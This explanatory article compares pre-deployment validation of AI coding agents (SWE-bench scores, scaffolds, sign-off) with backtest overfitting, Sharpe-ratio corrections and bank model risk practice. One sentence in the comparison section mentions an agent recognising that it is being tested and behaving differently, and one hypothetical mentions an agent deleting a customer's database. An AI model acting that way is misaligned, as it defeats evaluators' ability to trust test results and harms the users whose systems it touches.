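# Validating AI agents before deployment: lessons from backtest overfitting and model risk management

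## What is an AI agent validated for, and why compare it with a trading strategy?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and acting on the results. For example, a coding agent given a bug report opens files, runs commands, edits the code and tries again when something fails. Before a company releases an agent, it has to judge from test results how the agent will behave on new work. People in quantitative finance have made similar judgements for decades. An investment firm can simulate how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices, but must then decide whether to trust it with money. A bank must decide who may approve the mathematical models behind its loans and trades. Both have developed statistical methods and rules about who checks whose work, and both have a record of mistakes. How much of this applies to AI agents is an open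 question.

### Agents and benchmarks

An older definition of an agent in AI, anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, is broad enough to include a thermostat. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that many researchers instead treat being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it works in a more complex environment, needs less supervision, or lets the model decide what happens next.

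A language model only produces text, so other software has to open the files and run the commands. This software, called the scaffold, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that turn a model into an agent. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes one scaffold, SWE-Agent, which shows the model a file a hundred lines at a time and checks each edit for coding errors. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect results. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of coding tasks in an early scaffold and 28.3% in a later one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of "an agent" as a test of model and scaffold together. A test result therefore applies to a configuration, which is one particular combination of model, scaffold and settings.

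An agent benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, a grader that marks each attempt, and a score, usually the success rate (the share of tasks solved). Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a well-known one, *SWE-bench*, by filtering about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects down to the 2,294 that fixed a reported issue and came with usable tests. OpenAI later worked with 93 software developers to screen tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and released 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

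One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that `kernS`, a function that turns text into a formula, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and the codebase as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. When the research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark, the model takes one action at a time, such as a shell command or an edit, and reads the output before taking the next. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group also cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history so that the model can't look up the human solution.

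The grader then runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the human repair and passed after it. For this task, `kernS` must return the right formula for the input in the bug report. The second set passed both before and after the human repair, and is there to catch anything the agent's repair breaks. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

The best model Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 solved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench benchmark. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries, of which the top two tied at 79.2%. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and has estimated that 5% to 10% of its tasks contain errors, but it is still a good example of how agent benchmarks work.

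Part of any such score is luck, because a different 500 bugs would have given a different number. If the tasks are independent draws from a large population of similar tasks, the standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* tasks is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error is roughly how far the measured rate typically falls from the rate over the whole population. For a measured rate of 79.2% on 500 tasks, it is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends two standard errors either side of the measured rate, from about 75.6% to 82.8%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

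NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The formula above gives an interval for accuracy across the wider universe. The uncertainty about accuracy on these 500 bugs alone would be smaller, because it would come only from the agent's variation between runs. Even the wider universe includes only similar tasks. Brand and Denain found that a single project, the web framework Django, supplied nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the fixes within an hour. The standard error doesn't measure how differently the agent would perform on other kinds of work, such as redesigning a company's private payroll system.

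### Strategies and backtests

A backtest is a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the example of "crossing moving averages". Each day the investor computes a stock's average price over the last *m* days and over a longer period of *n* days, and owns the stock whenever the short average is above the long one. Backtesting this rule on twenty years of past prices gives a list of the gains and losses it would have made.

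Investors often condense that list into a Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (such as the yield on a government note), divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Suppose the rule beat the risk-free rate by 0.5% a month on average, with a standard deviation of 2%. The monthly ratio is 0.25, and multiplying by √12 gives an annual ratio of about 0.87. A more volatile rule that beat the risk-free rate by 1% a month, with a standard deviation of 6%, would have made more money, but its annual ratio would be only 0.58.

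A Sharpe ratio has a standard error, just as a success rate does. For independent, normally distributed returns, Bailey and colleagues give it as approximately √((1 + SR²/2*q*)/*y*), where SR is the annual ratio, *q* the number of returns per year and *y* the number of years. With five years of monthly data, the standard error for the rule in the example is 0.45. The rule's ratio of 0.87 is less than two standard errors above zero, so its five years of profits are compatible with a rule that has no merit.

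Both measures understate the risk of rare disasters. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes collects small, steady premiums, so its Sharpe ratio is excellent until a crash comes. A success rate counts one failure whether the agent harmlessly abandoned the task or deleted the customer's database.

### Why a good result may not last

In-sample data are the data used to build or choose a strategy, and out-of-sample data are data that played no part in either. The distinction matters because a computer can try every combination of *m* and *n* that a stretch of price history allows. The winning pair will look good on the years used to choose it, but it may not look good on other years. Bailey and colleagues call a backtest realistic only when in-sample and out-of-sample performance agree.

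Overfitting means fitting a strategy to chance features of particular data instead of to a pattern that will recur. Bailey and colleagues describe a researcher who adjusts a trading system until it no longer recommends trades she knows lost money. Each adjustment improves the backtest but may have no value next year.

Selection bias is the upward error in a result that someone reports because it was the best of several, and it can arise without any such tinkering. Suppose a developer tests ten configurations of an agent, each of which would solve exactly 79% of tasks in the long run. Chance scatters the ten measured scores around 79%, and the developer announces the highest. Nothing was wrong with any of the ten tests, yet the announced figure will probably be too high. In the language of finance the developer has run ten trials, where a trial is one strategy or configuration tried on the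 data, whether or not anyone reports it. (Anthropic uses the same word for a single attempt at a single task.)

Backtest overfitting combines the two problems. An analyst tries many variations of a strategy on the same historical data and keeps the one that best fits the noise in that data. *Backtest overfitting and the post-hoc probability fallacy* (2022) calls it "a form of selection bias under multiple testing". Corrections for the number of trials exist, but they require disclosure of that number, which Bailey and colleagues complain financial analysts rarely provide.

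Truly out-of-sample data are hard to get. A researcher who sets aside the last five years of prices has usually lived through those years and knows roughly what happened. Bailey and colleagues praise one exception, in which Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, using prices that did not yet exist.

SWE-bench tests agents on tasks drawn from public code. Brand and Denain consider it safe to assume that current models have trained on that code, and probably on the bug reports too. A developer who rewrites the prompt after each benchmark run also turns the tasks into in-sample data, even if they are labelled as test data. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that many agent benchmarks had inadequate hold-out sets (tasks kept back for a final check) and some had none.

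### Evaluation, validation and sign-off

People often call an AI system tested, validated or approved without distinguishing between the terms. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for an international standard, defines evaluation broadly as determining how far a system meets a set of criteria. Validation is evaluation against the requirements of the system's intended use, so it requires knowing the user and the context. Verification checks a system against its specification. These definitions are not settled, and in August 2026 NIST again invited comments on them with the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

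When deciding whether to release a system, it helps to distinguish evaluation, validation and sign-off. Evaluation here means measuring performance, which is narrower than NIST's use of the term. Validation judges whether the system is fit for a stated use. Sign-off is the recorded decision by a named person or body to allow that use within stated limits.

An insurer might want an agent to repair bugs in its claims software. A score of 79.2% on public Python bugs is the result of an evaluation. To validate the agent, the insurer would have to find out how well it works on an old, private codebase, how often its wrong repairs pass the tests, and whether the engineers who review its work notice them. The insurer might find the agent fit to draft repairs but not to change the live system unsupervised. Sign-off comes after validation, when the head of engineering might record that the agent may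 propose changes to the claims code but may not install them, and that the permission lapses if anyone replaces the model or the scaffold.

That last condition matters in practice. In February 2026, Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and re-tested key models, and performance improved significantly. An old result may therefore apply poorly to a new configuration, so validation covers only a particular configuration and use.

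Banks use the term model risk for the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Even a sound model can do damage when used outside its purpose. Banks' main defence is independent validation, a review by competent people who did not build the model and do not gain from its approval. Good validators also provide what bank supervisors call effective challenge, meaning they have the skill, incentive and standing to get a model changed or stopped.

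### The comparison and its two parts

Put side by side, the two fields match up roughly as follows.

| Finance | AI agents | The question in both |
|---|---|---|
| Trading strategy | Agent, in one configuration | Will it do well on cases nobody has seen? |
| Backtest | Benchmark run | How did it do on known cases? |
| Parameter search | Scaffold tuning | How many versions did someone try first? |
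| Live trading | Deployment | What does a failure cost now? |
| Model validator | Outside evaluator | Does the person checking gain from approval? |

The top four rows are part of a statistical argument. If choosing the best of many trials exaggerates the results of trading strategies, it should exaggerate those of agents too. The direction of the error follows from probability theory, but its size depends on the number of trials, the noise in the scores and how much the candidates really differ. An agent benchmark may be very different from a stock market in all three respects.

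The bottom row belongs to the institutional argument that builders are poor judges of their own work, and that independent checkers with real authority make better decisions. This is a claim about organisations, so a formula can't settle it. The two arguments need separate evidence because either could fail while the other held. Selection bias on agent benchmarks might prove small even where outside review was badly needed, or the statistics might carry over perfectly while the banks' system of validators proved too ineffective to be worth copying.

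Three differences between the fields could weaken the comparison. First, market signals are weak. Five years of returns were not enough to distinguish the strategy in the example above from a worthless one, whereas 500 tasks leave no doubt that an agent scoring 79.2% can fix bugs of that kind. Second, many of the models that banks validate only make predictions for someone else to use, such as a credit score, but an agent edits the file or issues the refund itself, and an early mistake can spread through its later steps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes agent systems as "capable of taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems" in a request for information that MeriTalk reported. Third, a moving-average rule does the same arithmetic in a backtest as in live trading, while an agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

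## How does choosing the best of many backtests mislead, and how is that corrected?

If a researcher backtests enough strategies that have no merit, some will do well by luck, and probability theory gives the expected size of the best result. Statisticians and finance researchers have built several corrections on this idea. Most require the number of trials, which analysts rarely disclose.

### How good the best worthless strategy looks

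Imagine drawing *N* numbers at random from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical draw lies near 0, but the largest lies well above it. Bailey and colleagues show that for large *N* the expected value of the largest draw is approximately

E[max] ≈ (1 − *g*) *Z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *g* *Z*(1 − 1/(*N*e))

*Z* is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so *Z*(0.99) is the value that 99% of draws fall below. The constant *g* is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. The largest of *N* draws should land near the level that only one draw in *N* exceeds, which is *Z*(1 − 1/*N*). Sometimes it lands much higher, which raises the average, so the formula gives a value 58% of the way from that level to the higher level that only one draw in *N* × e exceeds.

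One standard normal draw in 45 exceeds 2.01 and one in 122 exceeds 2.40, so the expected maximum for 45 worthless strategies is about 2.24 standard errors. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, its annual ratio measured over *y* years has a standard error of about 1/√*y*, or 0.45 for five years. The best of the 45 should therefore show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1 (2.24 × 0.45), although the expected future ratio of every one of them is zero. The moving-average rule in the earlier example had a ratio of only 0.87.

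The same arithmetic gives the following figures for other numbers of trials.

| Independent trials | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Best Sharpe ratio on five years of data | Years of data that hold the best to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 10.6 |

Bailey and colleagues call the number of years in the last column the minimum backtest length. Dividing the expected maximum by a given Sharpe ratio and squaring the result gives the minimum for that ratio. It is always below 2 ln(*N*) divided by the square of the ratio, which is easier to calculate by hand. They describe the minimum as necessary but not sufficient. It is a lenient standard, since with 45 worthless strategies and five years of data, the best one still shows a ratio above 1 about 44% of the time.

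Going from 100 trials to 1,000 raises the expected maximum Sharpe ratio by less than a third, so the first few dozen trials cause most of the inflation. Researchers also run many trials without noticing, because each added setting multiplies the number of variants. Bailey and colleagues point out that a strategy with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 variants. On one year of data, the best of 128 independent worthless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio above 2.6.

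*Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes an online tool that demonstrates this. The tool generates random daily prices with no trend, then searches for the best monthly trading rule. Each rule has an entry day, a holding period, a stop loss (the loss at which the investor sells) and a side (betting on a rise or on a fall). In the paper's example, the search covered about 20,000 combinations. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 in-sample and −0.18 on the out-of-sample prices that followed. Because the prices were random and had no trend, the rule's true Sharpe ratio was zero, and a small loss like this one is well within the range of chance.

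In real markets, the winning strategy can do worse than that. If prices tend to fall back after a run of gains, the strategy with the best past results is the one that gained most from the run, and it stands to lose most from the reversal. Bailey and colleagues simulated such a process, in which half of any deviation disappeared within about 138 observations, and found that better in-sample results went with worse out-of-sample results. They conclude that without controls for overfitting, "good backtest performance is an indicator of negative future results". This is too strong as a general rule, because in their simulations without a reversal, the winner's later performance averaged zero.

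### Why a hold-out set wears out

A researcher can choose a strategy on one stretch of data and then test it on a hold-out set that she has kept back. If she has never looked at the hold-out set and uses it only once, her estimate of the chosen strategy's performance is free of selection bias, however many strategies she tried first. Using the hold-out set again can reintroduce that bias.

Suppose a strategy fails on the hold-out set. The researcher shortens the holding period and tests again, then changes the stop loss and tests again, until a version passes. She never optimised anything on the hold-out data, but she used the results to decide when to stop, so the hold-out set has become in-sample data. If each of 20 worthless versions has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Backtest overfitting and the post-hoc probability fallacy*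 describes such repeated tuning as "tantamount to backtest overfitting". Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, add that outsiders can hardly tell when it has happened, since the final report looks the same either way.

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) objects to hold-out tests, even when the held-out data played no part in choosing the strategy, because such tests do not account for the number of strategies tried. The objection is only partly right. A single hold-out test at the 5% level passes a worthless strategy 5% of the time, whether it was the best of ten or of ten thousand. But a longer search through poor ideas makes the winner more likely to be worthless, and therefore makes a pass more likely to be luck.

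A hold-out set also leaves less data for the search. Harvey and Liu imagine a researcher with 1,000 observations. If she searches on half of them, some genuine strategies will look poor by bad luck and never reach the hold-out test. If she searches on 900, she keeps more of the genuine ones but has only 100 observations left to separate them from the flukes. Bailey and colleagues cite advice against using hold-outs with fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. Holding back the most recent prices also means designing the strategy without the data most like the future.

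The alternative is to search on all the data and demand a better result from the winner.

### Raising the bar

Statistical tests usually start from a p-value, which here is the chance that a worthless strategy would do at least as well as the one being tested. Researchers often get it from a t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error. The t-statistic equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a Sharpe ratio of 0.87 over five years gives about 1.94. By convention, a result is significant if the p-value is below 5%, which requires a t-statistic of about 2.

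That convention assumes a single test. If *N* independent strategies are all worthless, the chance that at least one reaches a p-value of *p* or lower is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten strategies and a 5% threshold, that chance is about 40%.

Bonferroni's correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of making even one false discovery below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, but it also rejects some genuine discoveries. Procedures that control the false discovery rate are more lenient because they limit the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted strategies. Harvey and Liu compare the methods on six strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06.

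| Method | What it keeps below 5% | Strategies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Chance of error in each test on its own | 5 |
| Bonferroni | Chance of even one false discovery | 1 |
| Holm | Chance of even one false discovery | 2 |
| Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli | Expected share of discoveries that are false | 4 |

Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five and so on, and stops at the first result above 5%. The second strategy passes because 5 × 0.009 is 0.045, but the third fails because 4 × 0.0128 is 0.0512. Under the method of Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli, the limit on the p-value rises with each step down the ranking. For the fourth of six strategies it is 0.0136, so a p-value of 0.0135 just passes, and so do all the strategies with smaller p-values.

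Which error matters more depends on the use. Harvey and Liu think a guarantee against any false discovery suits a space mission, where one faulty part is a catastrophe. They recommend controlling the false discovery rate in finance, because an investor who spreads money over many strategies can accept a few that don't work.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu, in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, applied this thinking to a whole field. Economists have proposed hundreds of "factors", such as a company's share price relative to its earnings, to explain why some shares earn more than others, and have tested them on much the same market history. Harvey and colleagues conclude that a newly proposed factor needs a t-statistic above 3, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.003, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. The right threshold depends on how many of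 the candidate factors are genuine. If many are, researchers can accept weaker results and still keep the share of false discoveries low, but if almost none are, even a threshold of 3 may be too low.

Investors often want a corrected Sharpe ratio rather than a pass-or-fail result, and a common rule of thumb is to cut the backtested ratio in half. Harvey and Liu replace this rule with a calculated "haircut". In their example, a strategy with an annual ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly returns has a p-value of 0.0008 as a single test. If it was the best of 200 independent trials, the chance that at least one of 200 worthless strategies would do as well is 15%. A single strategy with a p-value of 15% over the same period would have a ratio of only 0.32, so the haircut is 57%.

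Halving every Sharpe ratio cuts marginal strategies too little and strong ones too much, because the right haircut depends heavily on the strength of the evidence. Assuming 50 trials, Harvey and Liu calculate that a strategy of buying shares that are cheap relative to earnings, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 and a t-statistic of 2.99, loses half its ratio. A strategy that favours less volatile shares, with a ratio of 0.78 and a t-statistic of 7.29, loses only 8%. Across their calculations, ratios below 0.4 nearly always lose more than half, and ratios above 1 lose at most a quarter.

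These formulas need some assumption about how the strategies relate to one another. In 2000 the econometrician Halbert White proposed a test, the Reality Check, that uses the data to account for this relationship. The researcher first subtracts each strategy's average profit, so that none has any merit. She then resamples the historical dates many times, using the same dates for every strategy, and records the best result each time. If the real winner's result is not unusually high compared with these results, which are due to luck, she has no evidence of skill. Strategies that rise and fall together in the real data also do so in the resampled data, so near-copies do not count as separate attempts. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) notes that Hansen's 2005 refinement, the Superior Predictive Ability test, detects genuine winners more often because it recentres the distribution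 with which the winner is compared.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for two problems together, the choice of a winner from many trials and returns that do not follow a bell curve. Their measure compares the observed Sharpe ratio with SR₀, the ratio that the best of *N* worthless strategies should reach:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)SR²)]

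SR₀ = √*V* × [(1 − *g*) *Z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *g* *Z*(1 − 1/(*N*e))]

The bracket in the second line is the expected maximum from the start of the section. *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, so SR₀ rises when there are more trials or their Sharpe ratios vary more. In the first line, *T* is the number of returns, and SR and SR₀ are ratios per period (per day, for daily returns). Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard errors into a value between 0 and 1.

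The remaining symbols describe the shape of the distribution of returns. Skewness, γ₃, is negative when extreme losses are larger or more common than extreme gains. Kurtosis, γ₄, is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme returns of either sign are more common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator, which lowers an apparently good result. For a fund that sells crash insurance, this adjustment helps only after a crash, because until then the data don't include the losses.

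*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a programming guide, works through a strategy with an impressive annual ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, about five years. It was the best of 100 trials, whose annual ratios had a variance of 0.5. The returns had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The calculation runs as follows:

1. For 100 trials the expected maximum is 2.53. Multiplying by √0.5 gives an annual SR₀ of 1.79.
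2. Dividing by √252, for 252 trading days a year, converts both ratios to daily ones. The observed ratio becomes 0.157 and SR₀ becomes 0.113.
3. The gap of 0.045 times √1,249 is 1.58. Dividing by 1.24, the correction for skewness and kurtosis, leaves 1.28.
4. Φ(1.28) is 0.90.

An investor who requires at least 0.95 would reject the strategy. Most of the doubt comes from the number of trials. If this had been the only strategy tried, SR₀ would be zero and the result would be above 0.9999. With 100 trials but normally distributed returns, the result would be 0.94.

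Practitioners usually describe the deflated Sharpe ratio as the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero, allowing for the number of trials, the sample length and non-normal returns. The guide therefore interprets 0.90 as a 90% chance that the strategy has merit. Strictly, it means that a strategy with a true annual ratio of 1.79 would do worse than this backtest 90% of the time. To calculate the probability that the strategy has merit, an investor must also assume what share of such strategies are any good. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists five common errors, including the closely related one of reading a p-value as the probability that a strategy has no skill. The paper also derives a formula for returns that are both non-normal and correlated over time, since the classical formulas assume that each return is independent of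 the last.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

A different approach is to ask how well the selection method itself works. If choosing the best past performer is sensible, the strategy that wins on one part of the data should also do well on the rest. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of data splits in which the in-sample winner falls below the median out of sample. Bailey and colleagues estimate it with a procedure that they call combinatorially symmetric cross-validation:

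1. Make a table with a column for each of the *N* strategies and a row for each period, and fill in the returns.
2. Cut the rows into an even number *S* of consecutive blocks of equal length.
3. Choose half of the blocks as in-sample data and treat the rest as out-of-sample data. Repeat for every possible choice. With four blocks A, B, C and D there are six, starting with A and B against C and D. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 (the authors' manuscript misprints this as 12,780).
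4. For each split, find the strategy with the highest in-sample Sharpe ratio and look up its out-of-sample rank, counting from the worst. Divide the rank by *N* + 1 to get a number ω between 0 and 1.
5. Compute ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner ranks below the median. The PBO is the share of splits with a negative value.

The procedure uses every possible half of the blocks once to choose a strategy and once to test the choice, so no single lucky or unlucky hold-out period decides the outcome. Keeping the blocks whole preserves patterns that last for days or weeks. If four years of daily returns are split into 16 blocks, for example, each block covers a quarter of a year. The procedure works with any performance measure and needs only the table of results, so someone could try it on AI agents' scores, with tasks in place of trading days. Its main drawback is that each choice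 uses only half the data, so it tests a weaker selection process than the one the researcher used.

If past performance carries no information about future performance, the winner is as likely to land in the bottom half as in the top half, so the PBO is 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when its PBO exceeds 5%.

They illustrate the method with two backtests. For one of them, every in-sample winner had a positive Sharpe ratio, mostly between 1 and 3. Out of sample, about 78% of the winners' ratios were negative, and the PBO was 74%, so the researcher would have done better to choose at random. The other was a real investment strategy, for which only 3% of the out-of-sample ratios were negative and the PBO was about 4%. (The manuscript also prints this as 0.04%, probably because someone added a percent sign to the fraction 0.04.)

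Two other cases are more telling because the authors generated the prices themselves and so knew whether there was a real pattern to find. Both cases used 1,000 days of artificial prices and a search over 8,800 monthly trading rules. In one, the prices were pure noise, and the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. An ordinary single test put the chance that it was worthless below 1%. In the other, the authors raised the average return on the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54. An investor could not have told from these ratios that only one of the rules exploited a real pattern. The PBO separated them clearly, at 55% for the noise and 13% for the real pattern, but the suggested cut-off of 5% would have rejected both rules.

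Bailey and colleagues also checked the PBO estimates against theoretical values on simulated data. The average error was 2.1 percentage points and the largest was 9.9, and nearly all the errors were overestimates. In these simulations, they adjusted each worthless strategy to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole period, which forced a good first half to be followed by a bad second half. When all the strategies were worthless, the PBO therefore came out near 100%, instead of the 50% expected from independent halves. The check supports the computation, but real returns are not constrained in this way.

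Because the PBO depends on ranks, it can mislead about absolute quality. If all the strategies are excellent and about equally good, their order will be largely random and the PBO will be high, even though any of them would be a good choice. If they all lose money but one reliably loses least, the PBO will be low. Harvey and Liu's method instead tests whether each strategy's returns differ from zero, so the two methods can disagree without either being mistaken.

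Researchers can also manipulate the PBO. Leaving failed trials out of the table makes the winner's rank meaningless, and adding strategies that were bound to fail makes the winner look good by comparison. Searching for the strategy with the lowest PBO is another way to overfit, and Bailey and colleagues call this "a gross misuse" of their method.

### How many trials were there?

All the corrections above depend on an honest record of what the researcher tried. Bailey and colleagues compare omitting that record to a well-known fraud. A manager emails stock market forecasts to thousands of people, telling half that the market will rise and half that it will fall. Each month he drops those who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. If he starts with 1,024 people, after ten months one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row. That person cannot detect the trick from the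 forecasts alone. An investor shown a single excellent backtest is in the same position, even if the researcher is sincere.

The best remedy is to have software count the trials. The trading research system in *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) keeps a ledger of every distinct strategy its search evaluates and takes both *N* and *V* for the deflated Sharpe ratio from it. A full count can make the test hard to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a project with 545 trials in its ledger and only 139 days of test data. The resulting SR₀ was 0.26 a day, equivalent to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.1, and none of the strategies came close to it.

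Even a complete ledger misses some of the searching. Other people have already studied the same price history, and their failures influenced which ideas seemed worth trying. Choices made inside a strategy are also part of the search. *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals* finds that combining the best *k* of *n* indicators, each chosen because it worked in the past, creates a bias almost as large as choosing the single best of *n*^*k*. A researcher who combines the best three of 20 indicators may report 20 trials, or just one, but the bias is close to that from choosing the best of 8,000.

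Counting correlated trials as if they were independent causes the opposite error, making the correction too severe. A rule that buys on the eleventh of the month and one that buys on the twelfth hold mostly the same positions, so testing both amounts to little more than one trial. *VST* (2026), which chose its best strategies from 852 overlapping portfolios, therefore treats the SR₀ for 852 independent trials as only an upper bound.

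The formula should use the effective number of independent trials. Researchers estimate this by clustering similar strategies and counting the clusters, or by using principal component analysis to find how few underlying patterns account for most of the variation. In the search on pure noise described above, the winner's ratio of 1.27 was about 2.5 standard errors above zero. The formula gives 3.8 standard errors for the best of 8,800 independent trials and 2.5 for the best of 100. Judging by this single run, the search through 8,800 rules was equivalent to roughly 100 independent trials.

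Because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of trials, a moderate error in counting them does little harm. Mistaking 100 trials for 150 raises the expected maximum by only about 6%, but mistaking them for 8,800 raises it by half, which would be enough to result in rejecting many good strategies.

### What the corrections throw away

A stricter threshold rejects more strategies, including genuine ones. In real markets, nobody knows for certain which strategies are genuine, so it is hard to measure how many of them a threshold rejects. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, avoided this problem by planting genuine strategies among worthless ones. In the more realistic version of the experiment, Zheng created candidate strategies by adding random noise to the average returns of 29 Chinese exchange-traded funds, and gave some of them a small constant advantage.

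Zheng then compared two rules for choosing a candidate. The first was to always adopt the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. The second was to consider only candidates that passed a set of checks, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, and to adopt nothing if none passed. The table gives results from 400 runs at each strength of the planted advantage.

| Typical t-statistic of the genuine strategies | Always adopting the best: share of choices that were worthless | With checks: share of runs in which anything passed |
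|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 39% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 2% | 39% |
| 4.0 | 0.3% | 98% |

Almost everything that passed the checks was genuine. But at a t-statistic of 2.5, simply picking the winner was right 98% of the time, while the checks still blocked all adoption in 61% of runs. Zheng concludes that such checks make sense when signals are weak and a wrong choice does more harm than a missed one, but only hinder adoption when signals are strong.

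The experiment favoured the simple rule in one respect, because the strategies always included one with real skill. When all the strategies are worthless, a researcher who always adopts the winner is wrong every time, and without the checks she cannot tell that they are worthless. Pav (2019) found the same trade-off with another method, designed for judging the best of several correlated assets. It kept false discoveries to the intended rate but had low power, meaning that it often failed to detect real skill.

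Corrections can also fail unnoticed. In an early version of Zheng's experiment, the checks rejected every candidate, even genuine ones with a t-statistic of 4. Zheng had applied them to total returns, in which the market's swings were about three times as large as those of the individual strategies. The deflated Sharpe ratio could not detect a real advantage amid so much market movement until Zheng subtracted the market's return. Someone who had not planted genuine strategies among the candidates would have concluded that the candidates were poor.

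None of these methods can fix a backtest that is wrong for other reasons, such as unrealistic trading costs. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* points out that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple testing and still show very different Sharpe ratios in different simulation software. Passing the corrections also doesn't guarantee good results afterwards. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) combines the deflated Sharpe ratio, the PBO and other tests into a single grade, the MinervaScore. Zheng reports that the grade's developers calibrated it on 359,062 backtests and then tested it on real markets under a preregistered plan. The correlation between a strategy's grade and its later performance was 0.013, indistinguishable from zero.

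## How much of a backtested result survives live trading?

The statistical corrections estimate how much a good backtested result should shrink. Researchers have also measured the shrinkage directly by tracking strategies on prices from after the designers ran their backtests. Strategies typically lose between about a quarter and about three-quarters of their backtested performance, depending on who built them and how.

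### Strategies from amateurs and from banks

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with at least six months of out-of-sample results for 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where anyone could write and backtest a trading strategy. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility and maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) were more useful predictors. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtest, which is what overfitting would produce.

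Noise in the later results partly explains that low figure. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so if the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of them would explain only 11% of the variation in six-month results. The backtest Sharpe ratio was also a poor predictor. When Wiecki and colleagues used machine learning to combine many features of each backtest, they explained 17% of the variation in later results among strategies held back for testing.

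The winner of Quantopian's first contest described one case of overfitting in a forum discussion of the study. The winner searched the web for lists of the best-performing stocks of the backtest years, then tuned one setting to reduce the drawdown. The strategy did very well during the one-month contest but failed afterwards, so even an out-of-sample test can mislead if it is short.

The typical participant also did poorly on Quantiacs, a similar platform. Guecioueur (2023), in *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*, studied a dozen contests in which nobody could change a strategy after the start. The median Sharpe ratio was negative in many of them. However, the same people did better as they gained experience, so luck does not explain all the differences between participants.

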